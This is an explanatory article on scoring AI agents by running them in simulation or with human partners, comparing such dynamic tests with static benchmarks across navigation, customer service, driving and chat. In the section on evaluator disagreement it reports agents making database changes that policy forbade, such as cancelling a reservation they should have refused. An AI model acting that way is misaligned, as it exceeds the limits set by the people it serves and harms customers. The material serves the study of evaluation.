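# Scoring AI agents by running them in simulation or with human partners

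## What it means to score an agent by running it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on the results of its earlier ones. Examples include a customer-service program that looks up a booking and then changes it, and a robot that finds its way across a flat. Most agents now are built around a large language model and a harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and limits. Companies test agents before deploying them, and researchers test them to find out whether a new method beats an old one.

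For decades, most machine learning tests were static prediction benchmarks, in which researchers collected a fixed set of inputs, wrote down the right answers and counted how often a system's outputs matched. These benchmarks suit a system that labels photographs. They suit an agent less well because its tenth input depends on its first nine actions, so nobody can write that input down in advance. In dynamic evaluation, the agent acts in a simulated website, game or building, or together with a person, and its actions change what it meets next. Dynamic evaluation usually takes more resources than a static benchmark, and the two can produce different results for the same agent.

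### One platform, three kinds of submission

EvalAI, an open-source platform where researchers host AI competitions, supports both kinds of test. The paper that introduced it, *EvalAI* (2019), describes three ways to enter a competition.

The simplest way to submit a system for scoring is to upload a file of its predictions. In the Visual Question Answering challenge, a system gets an image and a question about it in ordinary language. Entrants run their models on the test questions on their own machines and upload the predictions, so the platform never runs the models. A server then compares the predictions with the correct answers, using a script the organisers wrote, and the accuracy goes on the leaderboard.

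In Embodied Question Answering, the organisers place an agent at a random spot in a simulated house and ask it a question, such as what colour the car is. The agent sees only the view in front of it, and it can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Because what it sees depends on where it walks, entrants upload the agent itself rather than a file of answers. They submit a trained model and the code to run it in a Docker image (a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run). The platform's server fetches the image, the model and the test environment, which is the software world the agent will act in. It then runs the agent and sends the result to the leaderboard. Entrants never see the test houses beforehand, which serves the same purpose as hiding the answers in a static benchmark.

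In 2019 EvalAI's developers were still building this route for Embodied Question Answering, but the platform already hosted a robot-navigation contest, the Habitat Challenge. Under the rules in *Habitat* (2019), entrants "upload code not predictions". The container had to repeatedly take an observation and return an action. In the paper's navigation task, an episode (one complete run from start to end) allows 500 actions, and the agent succeeds only if it issues a stop action within 0.2 metres of its target. The score for the episode is $S \cdot l/\max(p,l)$, where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $l$ is the length of the shortest route and $p$ is the distance the agent travelled. If the shortest route is 10 metres, an agent that travels 12.5 metres and stops in the right place scores 0.8, while one that stops a metre short scores 0, whatever route it took.

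The remaining method is to have a person interact with the agent. At a computer-vision conference in 2018, EvalAI hosted a challenge in Visual Dialog, a task in which an agent holds a conversation about an image. Entrants again supplied the agent. The platform posted a job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and connected whoever accepted it to the agent in real time. The worker talked with the agent and rated its responses on qualities such as correctness, fluency and consistency. After ten rounds, the platform posted the worker's rating directly to the leaderboard as the agent's score. Working with people creates problems that don't arise when scoring a file of predictions. Some workers close the window halfway through, so the platform has to reconnect them or start again with somebody else, and organisers may want a qualification test to keep careless workers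 out.

EvalAI is still operating, and its documentation (EvalAI, 2025) lists a self-driving contest in the CARLA simulator among the challenges it has hosted. Evaluation with human partners looks less well established, because EvalAI's hosting guide, *Host challenge*, sorts competitions into prediction upload and code upload and has no category for pairing agents with people.

### An average and an expectation

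The difference between the two kinds of score is easy to write down. Take a static benchmark with recorded inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, reference answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and a rule $s$ that compares an output with a reference. The score of a system $f$ is

$$S_{\text{static}}(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The inputs do not depend on $f$, so every system faces the same $x_i$. This makes static scores easy to compare.

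In a dynamic evaluation the thing to score is a trajectory $\tau$, the record of an episode: observations, actions, messages and changes of state. The scorer $R$ (a rule, a program, a model or a person) turns the trajectory into a number. The agent's score is the number to expect on average,

$$S_{\text{dynamic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}\,[R(\tau)], \qquad P(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; H(u_t \mid g_t)\; E(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, u_t).$$

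An episode begins in some starting state $s_0$. At each step, the agent $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$ given what it has seen so far, $h_t$. The partner $H$, if there is one, replies with $u_t$ given what the partner has seen, $g_t$. The environment $E$ then moves to a new state and gives the agent a new observation $o_{t+1}$. The probability of the whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of these events. The agent, partner and environment all contribute to it, so replacing the agent or the partner changes the situations that the test contains.

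Suppose an airline agent has to change a customer's flight. In seven runs out of ten, it asks for the booking reference and succeeds 90% of the time. In the other three, it guesses the booking from the customer's name and succeeds 20% of the time. Its dynamic score is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.69$. Now suppose a static test is built from recordings of a competent human clerk who always asks for the reference. Every recorded input includes the reference, so the agent scores 0.9. That score correctly measures how often the agent succeeds once it has the reference, but not how often it asks for it.

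Nobody can calculate the expectation directly for a real agent, so testers estimate it by running the agent and averaging. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) do this for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They write a trajectory as a sequence of the opening prompt, the model's first response, the environment's reply, the model's second response, and so on to the end. They run the whole benchmark $m$ times and estimate the expectation with the mean $\bar r = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j r_j$, where $r_j$ is the fraction of tasks that the agent solved in run $j$. Many published scores come from a single run ($m = 1$).

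### Several turns are not enough

*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines a setting as interactive when the system works in a loop with something outside itself (tools, an environment, users, other agents), when what it encounters next depends at least partly on what it did before, and when that dependence matters for the evaluation. By this definition, a scripted conversation does not make a test dynamic, because the tester fixed the later prompts in advance and they stay the same whatever the agent answers.

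A Visual Dialog test can be static or dynamic. If it gives the agent an image, a recorded conversation and the next recorded question, then compares the agent's answer with a reference, it is static even though it includes a dialogue. The test becomes dynamic when a Mechanical Turk worker reads the agent's answer and decides what to ask next.

Other features mislead in the same way. On Xuan and colleagues' account, tool calls do not count if they are only hidden computation that changes neither the state nor the evidence, and a model's private reasoning does not count either, since nothing outside the model responds to it. A test that marks final answers is static even if its questions change every month, although some researchers use "dynamic" for benchmarks whose questions they replace or regenerate so that models cannot memorise them. Uploading code does not necessarily make a test dynamic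 either. In EvalAI's "static code-upload" format, the host runs the entrant's program on a fixed dataset, mainly when the data are private. However, a task with a single tool call can be dynamic if the result of the call changes what the agent faces afterwards.

Xuan and colleagues also require the evaluation to judge the agent's trajectory as well as its end product, which is stricter than most purposes need. SWE-bench, a well-known set of real software bugs for coding agents to fix, meets only part of their definition. The agent reads files, runs commands and reacts to error messages, but the scorer only checks whether the final code passes a set of tests. Xuan and colleagues list SWE-bench as a halfway form, a "task-driven extension". For anyone interpreting the score, a looser criterion is more useful, namely whether the agent's actions change what it encounters next. SWE-bench meets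 this criterion because the agent's choices determine which files and errors it sees, so its result will vary from run to run.

A dynamic test can use a fixed list of tasks. The list sets $s_0$, where each episode starts, but not the steps that follow. Habitat's episodes come from a prepared dataset that gives each one a building, a starting position and a goal. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, gives the example of Asuka-Bench, which has 50 set web-development tasks but lets the coding agent revise its site after feedback from tests in a browser. A fixed list is generally the better design because it gives every agent the same starting points and so keeps some of the comparability of a static benchmark.

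### Partners and judges

People can have two roles in a dynamic evaluation. A human partner takes part in the episode and may ask questions, supply missing details, or lose patience. A human judge rates a recording or finished product that they had no part in making. In the formula above, the partner is $H$, which appears inside the probability of the trajectory, and the judge is $R$, which appears outside it.

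*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used judges. Im ran agents through 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and two annotators independently labeled 120 of them. They marked whether the agent had done the task correctly, whether it had followed the company's policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. Because both annotators read the same episodes, Im could compare their labels, and a third annotator could label those episodes later. A human partner's judgment can't be checked this way, because the conversation happened only once and a different partner would have had a different one.

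EvalAI's Mechanical Turk workers both talked with the agent and rated it, which makes their ratings harder to interpret. A low rating may come from a bad agent, a severe rater, or a worker whose odd questions made a decent agent perform badly, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. *EvalAI* describes storing the interaction along with the rating, which helps because independent judges can rate the recording later. Some tests replace the human partner with a simulated user, a language model that plays the person with the request.

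### Three questions to ask of a score

A score is reliable if repeating the measurement under the same conditions gives nearly the same result. Agent scores are often unreliable. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two harnesses, at two settings of the models' sampling randomness, on the 500 tasks of a checked version of SWE-bench. They repeated each combination ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. One model solved 21.4% of the tasks in its worst run and 26.4% in its best. Scores still varied when the sampling randomness was set to zero. The variation can be far larger on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports a model that scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. So a new agent that beats an old one by two or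 three points, on one run each, may not be better.

A score has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline tasks. This is probably because the right response in some of those tasks is to refuse the customer, which leaves the database unchanged, just as doing nothing does. If the scorer checks only the final database, it passes both an agent that correctly refuses and one that never acts.

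A highly reliable score can still have this problem. Im also had a language model read each transcript and return pass or fail. Asked twice about the same episode, the model repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts agreed with tau2-bench's own check of the final database in only 56.2% of episodes. That gap alone does not show which of the two is wrong, but the human annotators confirmed 11 episodes in which the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, and the model passed at least 10 of them. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation that it should have refused to cancel, but the conversation ended politely and the model passed it. The model's verdicts seem to have consistently measured how well the conversation read.

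External validity is whether a result holds outside the test. The 2019 Habitat Challenge gave every agent perfect knowledge of where it was relative to its goal, and a command to move forward always moved it exactly the intended distance. Neither is true of a robot in a real building, where satellite positioning is poor, wheels slip and small errors add up over a long route. The organisers knew this and planned to add noise measured on a real robot. The airline test has a different kind of problem, because an idle agent scoring 38% would be a serious flaw even if the simulated airline were perfect. Habitat did measure navigation, but under easier conditions than a real robot faces.

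The direct way to check external validity is to see how the agent performs outside the test. *Towards Open-World Mobile Manipulation in Homes* (2024) describes a 2023 household-robot competition in which entrants submitted containers for a simulated evaluation, and the organisers could then run the same containers on a physical robot. Such a comparison tests what Caban calls predictive criterion validity, which is whether the score forecasts performance in real use. Caban also lists content validity, which concerns coverage. For example, a benchmark of "tool use" that only counts successful calls to other programs covers only the part of tool use that is easy to count.

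### How far new benchmarks have moved

Wang's survey is the best available source on how common dynamic evaluation has become. It covers 14,767 papers, posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2022 and August 2026, that introduce or substantially update a test for language models or agents built on them. The cleanest comparison is between the first eight months of 2024 (1,683 papers) and the same months of 2026 (5,734 papers). A paper can fall under several headings.

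| Share of papers with this feature | Jan–Aug 2024 | Jan–Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction, with feedback that depends on the system's actions | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| Agents among the systems tested | 9.0% | 28.3% |
| Scoring by executing code or checking the environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Scoring by a language model | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Scoring against reference answers or metrics | 72.6% | 59.6% |
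| Scoring by human judges | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Fixed collection of items, tasks or starting states | 95.7% | 95.0% |

The share of new benchmarks that use interaction has tripled, and most of the rise is recent, as the share was still 15.4% in the same months of 2025. Even so, more than seven in ten new benchmarks in 2026 have no interaction that Wang's coding detected. Interaction has not replaced fixed collections. Of the 1,615 interactive papers in 2026, 1,441 also use a fixed collection, so the typical new dynamic test is a set list of tasks that agents work through live. Execution scoring is a weaker sign of change than it looks, because it includes tests that only run a model's finished code to see whether it works. Human judging's share has halved even though the number of papers that use it has risen from roughly 165 to roughly 270, because other kinds of scoring have grown much faster.

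These figures are uncertain because a language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, assigned all the labels from the text of the papers, and Wang did not measure how accurate the design labels are. Wang did check by hand whether a sample of 100 included papers belonged in the collection, and 99 did. If the model had mislabelled 5% of papers in each year, all in the direction least favourable to the rise in interaction, interaction would still have gained 8.7 points. The same amount of error could account for the small dip in fixed collections, so the dip is not good evidence of a decline.

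It is harder to put a limit on how many benchmarks the survey missed. A simple classifier first rejected about 85% of all papers based on their titles, abstracts and subject categories. Wang checked 200 of the 980,323 rejected papers and found no benchmarks. Finding none in 200 is compatible with up to about 1.5% of the rejected papers presenting benchmarks, or some 14,600 papers, as many as the whole collection. The real number is probably much smaller. The survey also leaves out benchmarks for agents that are not built around language models, which excludes much older work on robots and games, fields where running the agent was normal long before 2024.

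Finally, Wang counts the benchmarks proposed, regardless of how much they are used, so one that no one ever ran again counts as much towards that 28.2% as one that every laboratory reports. Xuan and colleagues looked at use more directly, comparing 43 families of benchmarks in recent model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba with 360 academic benchmark papers from 2024 to 2026. The companies' reports leaned more towards tests with tools, execution and interaction than the academic papers did, which leaned more towards fixed questions with a single marked response. The difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.029$), though 43 families is a small sample.

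## Deciding whether a fixed test set is enough

A static test is the place to start, because running an agent takes longer and gives a noisier result. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one simulated driving evaluation takes hours, and that the same model's score can move by about 5 points out of 100 between runs. Scoring a file of saved predictions takes a tiny fraction of that time and gives the same number whoever does it. If an organiser later finds a wrong reference answer, they can correct it and rescore every past entry without rerunning anything. A tester can also compare two systems item by item to see where they differ, which is much harder when each agent has encountered different situations.

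Those advantages are worth having only if the static score supports the claim the tester wants to make, and for agents it often doesn't.

### What a recording leaves out

An agent can leave the recorded states in a single step, as the airline agent did when it guessed at a booking, or drift away from them through small errors. *Post-Training and Test-Time Scaling of Generative Agent Behavior Models* (2025) describes a driving model that had to go straight at one intersection and turn right at another. Without feedback from the simulator, the model's planned path reached the goal both times. When the model had to keep replanning from its actual position, small drifts added up, and it covered 76% of the route going straight and 45% turning right.

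A recording also captures only one course of action, even when several would be acceptable. nuPlan, a driving benchmark that draws on 1,300 hours of real traffic, can score a planner (the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path) by how closely its path matches the human driver's. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) shows a scene in which a planner gets a low score for choosing a different lane from the human, even though it stays safely on the road throughout.

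Finally, the other drivers in a recording can't react to the planner. If it cuts in just ahead of another car, that car continues on its recorded path, while a real driver might brake or swerve. Wang and colleagues point out that there is an opposite bias too. A planner that keeps well clear of everyone looks safe against a recording, but it may never find a gap in live traffic.

### Fifty steps at 98%

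Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent gets 98% of recorded steps right. If its mistakes are independent and it is just as accurate in its own runs, it completes the task with probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$. The 98% is a correct measure of accuracy per step, but not of how often the agent completes the whole task.

The independence assumption matters because a tester can't work out the success rate from step accuracy alone. At a 2% error rate, an agent makes an average of one mistake per 50-step episode. An agent that made exactly one mistake in every episode would never succeed, while an agent whose mistakes all fell in the same 2% of episodes would succeed 98% of the time. Both agents have a step accuracy of 98%.

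Many real tasks also let an agent notice a mistake and undo it. Let $e$ be the chance of a mistake at each step and $r$ the chance that the agent repairs it before it does any harm. The chance of getting through $n$ steps is then

$$\big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^{n}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Mistakes repaired | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | none | 36% |
| 98% | half | 61% |
| 98% | nine in ten | 90% |
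| 96% | nine in ten | 82% |

The agent with 96% accuracy and good repairs finishes more than twice as many tasks as the agent with 98% accuracy and no repairs, although a static test would rank it lower. Recordings of a competent clerk or driver contain few mistakes to repair, so $r$ barely affects the static score. The formula somewhat overestimates agents' success because it assumes that repairs are complete and require no extra work, when some mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong customer, can't be undone.

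### The evidence from driving

Driving gives the clearest evidence because researchers can run the same model through both kinds of test. An open-loop test scores the model against a recording, while a closed-loop test scores it as it controls the car.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering models for CARLA, a city-driving simulator, varying the training data, network and training method. They measured each model's steering error on recordings of an expert driver, then had it attempt 25 routes in a town and weather absent from its training data. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared steering error and success rate was only 0.39 in size, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Of two models with similar error, one crashed in every trial, typically by turning at the wrong time or in the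 wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trials.

They then tried different recordings. The usual ones came from a forward-facing camera on a car that was driving well. The correlation rose to 0.54 with recordings in which steering disturbances pushed the car off course and the expert had to correct it. It reached 0.77 with two extra cameras facing left and right, which give views a car might have after straying from its line. So a static test can capture part of an agent's ability to recover if the recordings include situations that call for recovery.

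The choice of error measure also mattered in practice. Codevilla and colleagues checked 12 cases in which a developer might use the static score to pick the best setting, such as network depth. Choosing by squared error gave the best driver in 6 cases, while choosing by a measure that counted only errors large in proportion to the correct steering angle gave it in 10.

Five years later, Dauner and colleagues found something worse than a weak correlation. All scores in this table run from 0 to 100.

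| Planner in nuPlan | Open-loop | Closed-loop, other cars replay their recordings | Closed-loop, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM: fixed rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open: learned, with no information about other traffic | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed: simulates 15 rule-based paths and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid: PDM-Closed with learned changes to the later part of the path | 84 | 93 | 92 |
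| Replay of the human's own path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open uses only the car's recent motion and the centerline of its lane. It had the best open-loop score of any planner tested, but it drove badly. Across six planners, including three learned planners from earlier research but excluding the hybrid planners and the human replay, the rank correlation between open-loop score and closed-loop score with replayed traffic is about −0.89, meaning that closer imitation of the human went with worse driving.

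The hybrid planner shows how easily a static score can rise without the driving getting better. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, but the open-loop score covers eight. Dauner and colleagues therefore kept PDM-Closed's first two seconds and used a learned module to make the rest more like a human driver's path. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, and the closed-loop scores did not change. An early version of this hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which rewarded both kinds of score.

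The closed-loop numbers also warrant caution. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, reports the same pattern but notes that nuPlan's reactive traffic follows rules similar to IDM's, which may favour IDM. That can't be the whole explanation, because IDM also beat the best of the earlier learned planners, 76 to 73, when the traffic only replayed its recordings. PDM-Closed's 93 is more suspect, because its scoring function for choosing a path closely resembles the benchmark's own. The score for the human driver's path drops from 94 to 80 when other cars react, presumably because a car replaying that path cannot respond to them in turn.

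Testing a single component in isolation has the same weakness. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that predict where other road users will go, first on recordings and then inside a complete driving system on 50 difficult scenes. Cutting one predictor's parameters by 86% raised its average error from 0.60 to 0.64 metres (counting the best of six guesses). The car's driving score then stayed the same with one planner and rose from 0.82 to 0.85 out of 1 with another, though on 50 scenes that improvement could easily be luck. The effect of the planner is harder to dismiss. A crude predictor that used only each vehicle's current motion tied with the best learned predictors under the simpler planner but came last under the more sophisticated one, so no static score for the predictor alone could have correctly predicted both results.

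### A better static score for driving

Distance from the human's path is only one way to score a recording. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, takes a planned path of four seconds, plays it out among the recorded traffic, and checks it against rules. Wang and colleagues give its formula:

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}.$$

$NC$ measures whether the car avoids collisions that are its own fault, and $DAC$ measures whether it stays on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a crash can reduce the score for a scene to zero. $TTC$ measures the safety margin before a possible collision, $C$ measures comfort, and $EP$ measures progress along the route. A planner no longer loses points for choosing a different but safe lane. However, the traffic still doesn't react, and errors can build up for only four seconds.

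Wang and colleagues gathered published results for systems with both a static score and a driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. For distance from the human's path, they had seven systems and report a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score (it should be negative if less error means better driving). That figure appears to be a mistake, since recalculating it from the seven pairs in their table gives −0.14. Leaving out one weak system with an unusually large error changes it to +0.37. With seven systems, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 in size to pass the usual 5% significance test, so these numbers neither establish a relationship nor rule one out. The case against distance as a measure rests much more on the experiments of 2018 and 2023.

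For the NAVSIM score, the rank correlation across eight systems was 0.90. That is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.002$), but a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement comes from telling weak systems from strong ones. The correlation is 0.6 among the five systems with the highest NAVSIM scores, which are the ones a developer would be choosing between. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier figure, because the two groups have only three systems in common and the driving scores follow different rules. Most of the driving scores also seem to come from single runs, and Bench2Drive's scorer has faults, which the next section covers.

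The largest disagreement involves a system called SafeDrive, which ranked third of the eight on the static score and fifth at driving. Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive, which has the best safety scores, is too cautious and loses points for driving too slowly. The real cause is unknown, but their data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive's progress score of 84.3 is higher than those of the two systems that overtook it (82.3 and 81.8), and they say the version of the driving score in this comparison leaves out penalties for slow driving.

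Static scores predict closed-loop performance better when the systems differ in only one respect. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), researchers at the self-driving company Waymo trained models of a single design with increasing amounts of computing power. Prediction loss and the number of failures in closed-loop driving both fell along a power law, and the researchers conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar closed-loop trend from adding training data, with gains levelling off after about 20,000 scenes for models that learned by imitation. Open-loop and closed-loop scores may improve together simply because a larger or better-trained model is better at most things. That is enough for a team deciding whether to train a bigger version of its own model,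 but it doesn't help in choosing between two different designs, where the 2018 and 2023 studies found problems.

### When a person does the asking

A static test of a chatbot usually gives the model a complete, well-worded question, while real users write their own. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how this difference affects results on MMLU, a standard collection of exam-style questions. They put 396 of its multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning directly to two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They also paid people to answer the same questions while chatting with one of the two models.

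Without human partners, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. The gap between people using GPT-4o and people using Llama was 9 points when they went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points when they first tried each question by themselves. A company choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one could reasonably make a different choice if the gap were 5 points rather than 25.

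The narrowing occurs partly because users have knowledge of their own and sometimes catch a weak model's mistakes, and partly because they get worse results with a strong model than it gets alone. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts alone but that a user got wrong with its help. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. Often the user had asked a related question that left out something essential. Across the whole study, only 34% of conversations went the way the benchmark assumes, with the user passing on the question nearly word for word and submitting the model's answer.

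Some of the error came from the static test's format, which is easier to fix. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter, and scores from that format differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average. Letting the model answer freely, as it would in a chat, cut the difference to 10 points. Even then, the correlation across individual questions was only about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if users and the model alone were equally likely to get each question right.

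In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each person read a scenario written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then had to name conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

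| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Language models playing patients, with the models' help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Participants, with the models' help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants without a model did no worse at choosing the level of care than those with one, and they had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. A static test of the three models would have suggested that participants without a model would do worse on both.

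The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in between 66% and 73% of conversations, well below their results without users, partly because users left symptoms out. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with an incomplete description. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Neither problem can arise in a fixed test where the model receives the whole scenario and a program marks its reply.

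The simulated patients came closer to the human result on naming conditions, but they still succeeded far more often than people did. On level of care, they did about as well as the models alone. Their scores also didn't show which scenarios people found difficult, and for naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated. Bean and colleagues collected their human data in late 2024, so the models are now old, and the participants were acting out an illness. Newer models may well ask better questions, but finding out requires another test with people, because the old models' medical knowledge was not the main problem.

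### The same 120 tasks, static and interactive

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a more recent comparison, using current models and everyday physical tasks. In its simulator, an AI assistant sees what a person sees, as if through smart glasses, and can help only by talking. A second language model plays the person and carries out the assistant's instructions. At the end, the simulator checks whether every object is where it should be.

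They then made a static version of all 120 tasks. They stopped each recording just before the assistant had to respond, asked one short question, and had a language model compare the reply with a reference answer. Eight models took both versions. Their average success rate was 54% on the static version and 30% on the interactive one. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model on both, scored 62% and 42%.

| Type of task | Static | Interactive |
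|---|---|---|
| Decision, such as choosing the cheaper supplier | 65.0% | 60.6% |
| Accessibility: describing a scene for a blind user | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Finding a lost object | 46.9% | 26.3% |
| Planning under limits of time or equipment | 48.1% | 18.8% |
| Guidance, step by step | 43.8% | 12.5% |
| Prevention: warning before a mistake | 67.5% | 28.1% |

The static version's results were close to the interactive version's for decisions, which often depend on a single judgement about what is in view. They were furthest off for prevention. In the static version, the assistant is asked whether it should step in now, which tells it that this may be the moment. In the interactive version, it has to recognise that moment without being asked.

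Part of the gap has causes other than interaction. The interactive tasks are larger and marked more strictly, since a static item asks for one fact or instruction and accepts any wording, whereas an interactive task requires every object to end up in the right state. The interactive results also depend on the language model that plays the person. Still, the difference in task size matters, because a developer who reads the static score as a success rate overlooks it.

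The models' ranking changed less between the two versions than their scores did. The rank correlation is about 0.78 over the eight models, but some models switched places. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 52% to 39% on the static version but lost to it by 21% to 28% on the interactive one. Wang and colleagues also found that success rates were about 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks of a type than on the shortest. Compounding errors would produce such a drop, although longer tasks may be harder for other reasons, such as having more objects to find.

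### When a static test will do

A static test is enough when the claim concerns a single response to a given input. Examples are whether a model can read a warning label, pick the cheaper of two quotes, or predict a human player's next move in the card game Hanabi, a static test that a later section describes. If the claim is that an agent completes tasks or helps people, a static test should stand alone only if all of these conditions hold:

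- In its own runs, the agent stays close to the states in the recordings, or the recordings include mistakes and recoveries.
- The scorer accepts every valid action, and not only the one that somebody happened to take.
- Nobody in the real task would react to the agent within the stretch that the score covers.
- Someone has compared static and interactive scores on agents that differ in the same ways as the ones now up for comparison.

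An evaluator can check the first condition with little effort by running one agent for perhaps 30 episodes and counting how many follow the recorded course from beginning to end. Chang and colleagues' 34% came from a count of this kind, and a figure that low is reason enough to stop relying on the static score.

The last condition can be checked by running five to eight agents through both tests on the same tasks. The agents should vary in design as well as size, and one should be a simple program that lacks the ability in question, as PDM-Open lacks any information about traffic. If that program does well on the static test, the test has failed. The level and the order of the scores should be compared separately, because the order can be roughly right while the level is 24 points too high, as in InteractiveWorld. Four agents will come out in the same order on both tests by chance one time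 in 24, and five agents one time in 120, so five is about the minimum, and is enough only if the two orders match exactly. With eight, the rank correlation should be at least 0.74. The pairs of agents with the closest scores should also be checked separately, since a high overall correlation may only mean that both tests separate good agents from very bad ones.

If the check fails, running only the agents that score best on the static test can discard good ones. On nuPlan, this would have removed IDM and PDM-Closed, which had the two lowest open-loop scores but drove best apart from the hybrids. A safer filter removes only agents that lack an essential ability, such as producing a valid command. If the check succeeds, it needs repeating once developers start tuning their agents to the static score, because they may raise it without changing the agent's behaviour, as happened with PDM-Hybrid.

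## Running a submission in a simulated environment

If a static test won't support the claim, the next option is to run the agent in a simulated environment, with no people involved. The organiser decides who supplies the code, what the agent can access, when a run ends and what counts as success. Several of these choices can change an agent's score by more than the difference between two good agents' scores.

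Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, describe a simulated shop and a simulated airline in which an agent handles customers' requests. (The later tau2-bench supplied the episodes that Im's annotators labelled.)

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |
| Customers | 500 | 500 |
| Other records | 50 products, 1,000 orders | 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that change the database | 7 | 6 |
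| Other tools | 8 | 7 |

The agent gets a written policy for each part. The tools enforce some of the policy's rules, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules itself. For example, the airline's baggage allowance varies with membership and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts any number of paid bags the agent enters. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees.

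In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows a return or an exchange on an order, but not both. The customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. After the conversation ends, the scorer sets $r_{\text{action}}$ to 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, in which the only change is the return of the bottle. It sets $r_{\text{output}}$ to 1 if the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The score is $r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$, so the agent has to pass both checks, but it is free to choose what to look up and how to word its messages.

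### Who supplies the code and the harness

Entrants can submit a complete agent as code, as in EvalAI's container route, or the organiser can run a model through its provider's programming interface. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, does both for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. It runs a competition for complete agents on Kaggle, a site for machine learning contests (ARC Prize, 2026). The leading entry in June was a small open-source model that played by writing and running Python. For commercial models, ARC Prize supplies a harness and calls the model itself.

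Organisers have more control when they run submitted code themselves. They can disconnect the machine from the internet and rerun exactly the same agent a year later. With a commercial model, every request sends part of a hidden task to the provider's servers, and the provider may change or withdraw the model. But the companies with the strongest models rarely share the weights, so organisers usually have to test those models through the provider.

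The harness controls what the model sees and remembers, and on ARC-AGI-3 it has had a larger effect than most differences between models. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read some of the model's attempts and traced much of the trouble to the standard harness. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

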